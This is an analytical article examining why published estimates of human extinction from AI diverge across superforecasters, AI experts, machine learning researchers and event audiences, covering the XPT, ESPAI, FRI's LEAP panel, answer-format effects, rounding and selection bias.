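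Several of the highest public estimates also depend on an assumption. Geoffrey Irving's 50%, for example, applies only if someone builds superintelligence. If he thought there was a 60% chance of that, and no comparable danger without it, his overall estimate would be 30%.

### How much of each gap comes from the event?

The XPT's two groups are the easiest to compare because both were asked about the same outcome, deadline and cause. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and differences in the event can't explain any of that gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, however. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each median might vary with a different sample of similar people. The intervals are 0.10 to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49 to 10% for AI experts, so they overlap slightly.

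Other specialists in the XPT also gave much higher answers than the superforecasters. The median was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Their confidence intervals start at 1% and 1.9%, both above the top of the superforecasters' interval. Metaculus forecasters gave 2% on nearly the same question, about five times the superforecasters' figure, so some of the remaining disagreement is among forecasters.

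The other gaps can be adjusted for only roughly. In the table below, the high end of each range assumes that people who estimated "extinction or disempowerment" were thinking only of extinction. The low end assumes that extinction made up a quarter of their figure, the share Greenblatt estimates for takeovers.

| Groups | Published figures | Published gap | Gap for extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
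| AI experts and superforecasters | 3% and 0.38% | 8 times | 8 times |
| Machine learning researchers and superforecasters | 5% and 0.38% | 13 times | About 3 to 10 times |
| Summit attendees and superforecasters | 25% and 0.38% | 66 times | About 6 to 25 times |

The calculation for the researchers starts from 3.9% to allow for the earlier deadline. The one for the summit attendees uses the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes instead of their 0.38% for extinction from AI, because the attendees could count disasters from any cause. These calculations are illustrations, since medians from different groups can't be multiplied as reliably as one person's probabilities.

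If machine learning researchers would estimate extinction alone about as the XPT's AI experts did, the difference between the events surveyed explains little of the gap between 5% and 0.38%. It would account for the drop from 5% to 3%, but not the eightfold drop from 3% to 0.38%. However, those experts included policy and safety specialists, and typical researchers might give a lower figure. For the difference in events to explain the whole gap, extinction would have to make up only about a tenth of the researchers' probability. That is possible, because ESPAI's respondents never gave a separate figure for extinction.

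Differences in the event being estimated explain much less of the gap between the summit attendees' 25% and the machine learning researchers' 5%. Both figures cover extinction or disempowerment, and the summit's deadline of 2100 should, if anything, have lowered its figure. The attendees could include disasters unrelated to AI, and some may have counted milder kinds of disempowerment. But to explain the whole gap, those additions would have to make up four fifths of the attendees' estimate, which is hard to believe because most of them work on the dangers of AI.

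## How far does the form of the answer change the number?

People can give very different probabilities for the same event depending on the answer format. When FRI surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another. ESPAI's respondents and both groups in the XPT answered in percentages, so the format can explain the gaps between them only if it affects some people more than others. But it could have raised all of their estimates.

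### The experiment on the public

To compare the XPT's participants with ordinary people, FRI recruited 912 college graduates through an online survey platform and asked them to estimate risks as percentages. It later gave the same group a list of ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

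| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after seeing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI. Their first answer for AI, 2%, was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the drop should make us pause over the forecasters' numbers too, since the public's first answers were roughly the same as theirs.

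The answers in the second format aren't necessarily better. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate for all causes, including natural ones, was 1 in 15 million, which is 600 times smaller. The format made much less difference to how the public compared AI with other dangers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second.

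### Percentages, odds and examples

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its experiment can't show which lowered the answers. In the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributed the lower answers to the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages for things like elections, where the chances lie between about 5% and 95%, and odds for things like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

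Another commenter thought the examples mattered more, because people's answers tend to drift towards numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. The commenter suggested showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group more common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of a die landing on five.

Older research suggests that both explanations are partly right. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates, and showing people the probabilities of other risks didn't weaken that effect. But seeing them did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

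FRI later repeated its survey without the rarest example. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant only that the risk was as low as anything on the list. In that case, their answers show that they thought extinction very unlikely, but not how unlikely.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, but it shows how a comparison can improve an estimate.

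### Are experts affected too?

FRI also gave XPT participants anchors, in background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median was 6% in the first stage of the tournament and 3% at the end, so they may have been reluctant to move far from a familiar number.

The superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, so the list alone can't explain the gap between the groups. The experts may also have given estimates close to earlier ones because they found the same arguments convincing. And anchoring may have kept some answers down. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

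An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied to the commenters that the format probably affected the XPT's participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed a view on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic who had blamed the format agreed but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If the change of format cut the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both effects would be much smaller than the effect on the public. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, which would almost close the gap between the groups.

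Nobody knows whether anything like that would happen. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. The best evidence would come from asking both groups the same questions and randomly assigning each person to one of the two formats.

FRI has started to study how to ask about very small probabilities. In a post written with FRI, Morris explains that people tend to ignore very unlikely events in daily life but overestimate their chances when asked to think about them. Morris and FRI propose testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Another method would be to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as lightning.

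Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, has led a large experiment on how people forecast events with low and moderate probabilities. Researchers can check such forecasts against known risks without waiting for a catastrophe. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but the team then had data from only a few hundred people, and he wasn't sure the result would hold with more data.

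### Do researchers who write 5% mean 5%?

Machine learning researchers rarely have to estimate the chances of very rare events, and a box that accepts any number from 0 to 100 may encourage whole numbers. A researcher might write 5% when 0.01% would be closer to what she believes. Karger gave a similar example from outside the field. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then, as Karger recalled, put it at about 15%.

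In AI Impacts' document on ESPAI's methods, Katja Grace answers this objection by arguing that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but thinks they have to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5%. But FRI's public respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction and later a median of 1 in 15 million, so some people apparently write 5% without firmly believing the chance is anywhere near that. Researchers are probably better with numbers than the public, but nobody has tested them in this way.

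Grace's better argument is that if respondents who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, it is unclear what those who answer 10% or 50% mean. On ESPAI's broad question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. It would be strange if so many researchers believed the risk was at least 10% and hardly any believed it was around 5%.

She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed FRI's enormous effect only once, and that even if it proved common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. If thinking about other rare events made people cut their estimates permanently, she would expect researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI to give lower numbers than other researchers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This last argument is weak, because people who think the risk is tiny have less reason to keep thinking about it.

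The objection is a bigger problem for the median than for the mean. If all of the 53% of respondents who answered below 10% on the broad question really meant something close to zero, the median would be close to zero too. The mean would fall from 16.2% to no less than 10.9%, because those respondents contributed at most 5.3 percentage points to it. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting only those would leave the median at 5% and hardly change the mean.

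Rounding can also make a median look more precise than it is, as a commenter noted about the XPT. Suppose 35 out of 100 people answer below 5%, 30 answer exactly 5% and 35 answer above 5%. Another sample of similar people would almost certainly also have a median of 5%, so the confidence interval would be very narrow. But the 30 people who answered 5% might believe anything from 3% to 7%.

### People who answer zero

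At every stage of the XPT, at least one superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at exactly zero. They may have been rounding down a very small number, but a true zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

A few zeros barely affect a median, but a single zero reduces the geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used, to zero unless someone removes it first. Answering zero is also risky under the logarithmic scoring rule, which Metaculus has used, because the forecaster receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no number of good forecasts can make up for this penalty, and argues that uncertain forecasters therefore have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. That incentive was weaker in the XPT, which scored long-range forecasts by how well people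 predicted each other's answers.

Even a confident sceptic should usually answer above zero, because her argument might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows how much this matters for tiny risks. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that the report is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million, the overall probability is:

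0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is one in ten million, about a hundred times the report's own figure.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that AI cannot wipe out humanity, and thinks the chance of extinction is 2% if the argument fails. Her estimate should be 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. To get down to the public's 1 in 30 million, she would have to put the chance that her argument is wrong at only 1 in 600,000, and few people could justify that much confidence in an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

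### Why small errors matter more for small numbers

Suppose two people each overstate their estimate by one percentage point, one writing 1.1% instead of 0.1% and the other 21% instead of 20%. The first answer is eleven times the person's real estimate, while the second is only a twentieth too high. For a population of eight billion, each error adds 80 million expected deaths, but the first is much more likely to change someone's priorities. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%. A 0.1% chance of extinction from AI is close to that, while a 1.1% chance is about fifteen times as high.

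Small errors can therefore change the apparent size of the disagreement between groups. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If both groups had overstated their beliefs by 0.3 percentage points, their real medians would be 2.7% and 0.08%, a ratio of about 34. If both had understated them by the same amount, the ratio would be about five. The same errors would leave the ratio between the summit attendees' 25% and the machine learning researchers' 5% at about five.

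### Do time and rewards help?

ESPAI's respondents got a flat fee for completing a short questionnaire, while XPT participants could win prizes and had to explain their forecasts. One XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics.

The XPT's estimates changed fairly little during the tournament. Between the first stage and the last, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median halved. Karger was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the experts' fall because news during the tournament could have caused it. Even if debate caused all of it, the experts' estimate changed by a factor of two, while the new format and examples changed the public's by a factor of 600,000.

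Written explanations show why a forecaster thinks the risk is high or low, which a survey number alone doesn't. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the XPT's explanations mostly described possible scenarios and didn't use quantitative models. A scenario in which AI seeks resources in space and leaves the Earth alone is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 0.3% and 0.03%.

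Rewards for accuracy can't easily correct the smallest estimates either. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while overstating every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

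## What happens when the groups answer the same questions?

When FRI asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions in 2026, the two groups gave much the same forecasts of how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to expect AI to cause serious harm, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. FRI's summaries don't include the superforecasters' or the public's answers to that question.

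### Who is on the panel

These forecasts come from LEAP, which FRI launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years, with a new survey about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's launch paper, says LEAP aims to find out what experts and the public believe about AI's future and why. Panellists therefore explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI repeats some questions to see whether opinions have changed.

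The table shows who belonged to the panel in late 2025 and how many people answered one survey that August and September, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Group | Members | Answered Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry professionals | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
| AI policy researchers | 119 | 97 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 |
| Public | 1,400 | 1,022 |

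About 82% of the experts answered, compared with 15% of the people ESPAI reached, although LEAP's members had already agreed to take part.

Fewer than a quarter of the experts are computer scientists, but the mix of fields may not matter much for forecasts of AI progress. In the first three waves, FRI compared the four expert groups' forecasts 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. But economists and computer scientists who agree about progress could still disagree about danger.

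Most of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. FRI weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting for traits like age can't correct for their unusual engagement with surveys.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. FRI reported the average expert's estimates, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances of those scenarios happening. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, FRI corrected its report and announcement.

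The two quantities can be very different. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is almost certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

The mistake could also distort estimates of risk. FRI later asked how likely a catastrophe would be under slow progress and under rapid progress. The experts never gave 28% and 23% as the chances of those two scenarios, so those figures are the wrong weights for combining the answers.

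### How fast will AI advance?

In the first waves, LEAP's experts expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies did. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May that it could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The company leaders have so far been closer to the truth about progress in AI itself, and only slightly too optimistic, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

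Superforecasters were a little more cautious than the experts in 2025. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of comparisons, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. For example, they expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the experts expected 20%.

By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, most of that difference had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required a commercially available system to outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

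FRI also repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of general AI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not in the summary |
| Median year, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not in the summary |
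| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Mean expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean expected impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the shift. In 2025, superforecasters most often said AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade". By 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", as the experts already had.

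The years 2050 and 2047 are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

People within each group also disagreed a lot, even though the groups' medians were similar. In 2025, for instance, the most optimistic quarter of experts thought AI-discovered drugs would account for about half the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected about a tenth.

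### Smaller disasters and global catastrophes

For the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would, before the end of 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to involve AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

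So the superforecasters on the panel don't think AI is harmless, but they were the most hopeful of the three groups about its overall effect. In the eighth wave, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. These views are compatible because a technology could kill 50 people in an accident and still do far more good than harm.

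The public's 35% seems surprising given the polls in which most Americans call AI a danger to humanity. One explanation is that the public expects slower progress than the experts do. In the early waves, it predicted less progress in 71% of comparisons.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, using the same threshold as the XPT. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without assuming either scenario.

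| Experts' median for an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous, because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before that could happen. Someone who reasons this way can, without contradiction, give a high probability to smaller disasters and a very low one to a disaster that large.

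The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, or 15% if AI progress was rapid. FRI also calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was about two thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but these figures all imply a risk of roughly 5% from causes other than AI. The typical expert therefore doesn't seem to think that rapid AI progress would much change the risk from wars and pandemics.

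When asked without any assumption about progress, the experts gave 5% by 2100, which lies between the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT in 2022 and the superforecasters' 2.13%. The difference between the two expert estimates doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the XPT's group was much smaller and chosen differently.

Superforecasters and members of the public also took part in the ninth wave, but neither of FRI's summaries gives their medians for a catastrophe. Those medians would show most directly whether the 2022 gap has narrowed. Good Judgment made a related complaint about the fifth wave in its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), saying that FRI's short post had left out nuance from its full report. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in how others describe them.

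LEAP's question is also about catastrophe rather than extinction. The XPT's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe. If LEAP's experts thought the same, their 5% would imply an extinction risk of a little over 1% by 2100, about three times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a different group of experts.

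### Forecasts from AI models

FRI has asked four leading AI models a similar catastrophe question. On 10 September 2026, their median estimate was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 estimate is about three times that of LEAP's experts, and the 2100 estimate is about two and a half times theirs.

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Even if the estimates had agreed, that would have been weak evidence that they were accurate, because the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including the published forecasts they were being compared with. FRI takes the estimates seriously because one AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July.

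When the Forecasting Research Institute presented these results, it contrasted its experts' forecasts with a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", which it attributed to Amodei. His 25% was not specifically for extinction and had no deadline, so the comparison makes the difference between him and the experts look more exact than it is, though the difference may be large.

### Can the pace of AI still explain the gap?

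The superforecasters' estimates of extinction may have been low in 2022 because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive soon, but LEAP's superforecasters now expect it slightly sooner than its experts do. If the groups disagreed only about timing, their estimates of extinction should now be about the same. Any remaining gap must have another cause, such as different views on whether people could control advanced AI or whether it could reach every survivor.

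LEAP's published results don't show how large the remaining gap is. Superforecasters might have raised their estimate of extinction along with their forecasts of progress, in which case different expectations about the pace of progress explained much of the original disagreement. Or they might have changed their minds about AI's abilities but kept their extinction estimate near 0.38%.

Earlier studies make it unlikely that the whole gap has closed. In the XPT follow-up and METR's pilot study, experts and superforecasters still disagreed sharply when asked to suppose that general AI had arrived or that progress had sped up. But those participants were only imagining faster progress, and people who have come to expect it may think harder about what would follow. LEAP's superforecasters and experts are also different groups from those in the XPT, so some of the apparent convergence could come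 from a difference in participants.

Different expectations about the pace of AI progress could still explain part of the difference between these groups and AI safety leaders. At the 2026 summit, the median attendee expected general AI by 2033, at least fourteen years earlier than the LEAP medians. The definitions differ, but LEAP's was in some ways easier to meet, because it left out physical work and allowed the AI to cost more than a human.

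People can also agree about when AI will reach a certain level but disagree about how much the world will then change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its tenth wave, held in June and July 2026, on the benefits of AI. The median expert expected US life expectancy to be highest under rapid progress, the scenario in which experts also see the most danger. It would reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than under slow progress.

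But their forecasts for the economy were fairly modest. Even assuming AI could match the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year recently, and gave only a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more. Someone who thinks such AI would transform the economy within a few years could agree with these experts about when it will arrive and still expect a much more dangerous century.

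## How much of the gap comes from who is in each group?

Who is in each group probably explains much of the gap between AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers, because people seldom go into safety work unless they already think the danger is serious. It may also explain part of the gap between the XPT's experts and its superforecasters. The machine learning researchers' 5% estimate is harder to explain this way, although 85% of the people ESPAI contacted didn't respond, and their views may differ from those of the people who did.

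### How selection changes a median

Selection into a profession can create a gap between two groups' estimates even if their members all know the same things about AI. Suppose 45 of 100 equally informed students put the chance of extinction at 1%, 35 put it at 5% and 20 put it at 30%. Their median is 5%. If the 20 most worried students become AI safety researchers and the rest do other work, the safety researchers' median will be 30% and everyone else's will be 1%, so both groups will differ from the original median.

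Who ends up in a survey depends on where the survey team looks. A team that finds AI experts through organisations working on existential risk will reach a more worried group than a team that takes names from conference papers.

After the invitations go out, the makeup of the sample depends on who chooses to answer. If a team invites 500 worried people and 500 unworried ones, and 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply, two thirds of the answers will come from worried people.

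A selection effect doesn't show which group is right. Some people become safety researchers because they studied the evidence and found it alarming, so their high estimates partly reflect that evidence.

### ESPAI's question at a Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, asked the audience a slightly altered version of ESPAI's broad question before and after the discussion. They report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

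About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Their mean was about 50%, compared with 16.2%.

Only ten attendees described their knowledge of the arguments as expert-level, and about 40% were retired or worked in a non-scientific field outside academia. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who had read little. The high estimates therefore seem to come mostly from the kind of people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title.

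Some of the difference from ESPAI has other causes. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. They also had people choose from seven probability ranges instead of entering their own number. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone who has no idea. Their survey also came more than two years after ESPAI, and AI had advanced in that time.

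A second question, which used the exact wording of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, allows a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same sentence in 2024, about 40% agreed. The undergraduates were younger and answered two years earlier, but such a wide gap between two Harvard groups suggests that choosing to attend the talk made a large difference.

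Who attended the event explains much more of the gap than hearing the arguments does. The audience started 34 percentage points above ESPAI's respondents, and its mean estimate rose by about 6 points during the event.

### Did worried researchers answer ESPAI more often?

ESPAI's critics suspect a milder version of the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes three researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email, as she does most requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that the people who did reply were more junior and more eager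 to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

Only Dietterich's case clearly supports the charge, since his scepticism kept him out of the results. Van Erven is also a sceptic, but one whose answers were included. Mitchell was right about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But this probably had little effect on the median, because the most cited respondents gave almost the same answers as everyone else.

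Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there often study present harms such as discrimination and might well have given lower estimates of the probability of extinction.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on how they felt about extinction. People who opened the survey could look at up to three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and of those pages, only the third mentioned extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end.

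Even if all 492 people who left early had answered zero, the median would have barely changed. Among the respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. Including the 492 zeros would reduce that share to about 49% and put the median just below 5%. The true effect must be smaller, because many of those people probably left before they saw the word "extinction" or because they were busy.

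Some people may have recognised the survey team, since the emails named AI Impacts and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including MIRI's, and found no clear effect on how many people replied, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. Critics have also objected that some of the team's funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think, and that she has written a long piece of counterarguments to the case for extinction.

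The best evidence against the charge that worried respondents raised the median comes from those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are worried about it, yet this group's median was also 5%. Safety researchers probably did respond more often than others, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited, but the overall median doesn't depend on them.

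### How small a bias would be enough?

None of this shows what the 85% who didn't respond think. A researcher who considers all speculation about AI's future worthless could delete the invitation without knowing that the survey would mention extinction. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence but vaguely senses that AI is becoming very powerful might find the same email interesting. Both would count as having thought little about the subject, so that group's 5% median doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

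The difference in response rates would not have to be large to affect the median. If 17.4% of the invited researchers who would answer 5% or more had replied, and 12.6% of those who would answer less, the overall response rate would still be 15% and 58% of the answers would still be 5% or higher, even though the two groups were the same size among everyone invited. With any larger difference, the median among everyone invited would be below 5%.

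The median for all researchers might not be far below 5%. Many of the respondents who answered less than 5% presumably wrote 1%, 2% or 3%, so it would take a much greater difference in response rates to bring the median down to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Non-response can also lower the survey's median. Researchers in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%.

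One way to check whether people who skip a survey hold different views is to follow up with them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), an early survey about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. One invited speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", so they worried that sceptics were staying away. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, but only three replied. Those three didn't expect such machines especially late, which didn't support the worry, but three people are far too few to settle it.

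AI Impacts was even less successful in 2024, when it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands did. Two of them mentioned fears about the effects of such research, for example that long-term risks would draw attention away from present problems. A better test, which AI Impacts suggests, would be to pay some people much more than $50. If more of them replied and their median was lower, the 5% would be too high.

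### Comparing response rates

A response rate puts an upper limit on non-response bias but doesn't show its size. It also doesn't account for any bias in how the team chose whom to approach.

| Survey | Whom the team approached | Approached | Answers used | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
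| University College London, 2024 | People who had posted AI papers online | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| IST, 2026 | National security practitioners found through professional networks | 350 | 111 | 32% |
| Harvard event, 2026 | People at a talk about extinction from AI | About 180 | 89 | 49% |

The Harvard study has the highest response rate and the least typical respondents. Almost half of the audience answered both times, but the audience was self-selected. The surveys by Rob Bensinger and IST have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since both went mostly to people who already worked on AI risk or whom colleagues had recommended.

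The 2023 ESPAI's 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Zhang's survey had a somewhat higher response rate than ESPAI and a lower median for an "extremely bad" outcome, 2%, as one would expect if worried people are more likely to reply. However, AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than the 2023 one, and its median was still 5%.

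AI Impacts contrasts the 15% response rate of its survey, ESPAI, with a 4% rate for the University College London survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, report 7.6% because they count everyone who started it. If we count only people who finished, the rates are about 14% for ESPAI and 5% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, so their finding is at least as open to doubt as ESPAI's 5% estimate of extinction risk. The London finding could be off in either direction, since people who care about AI's effects on society may worry more than their colleagues about extinction or more about other problems.

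### The XPT's experts

FRI looked for experts at organisations working on existential risk, at universities and in AI labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and FRI picked those with the most expertise. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

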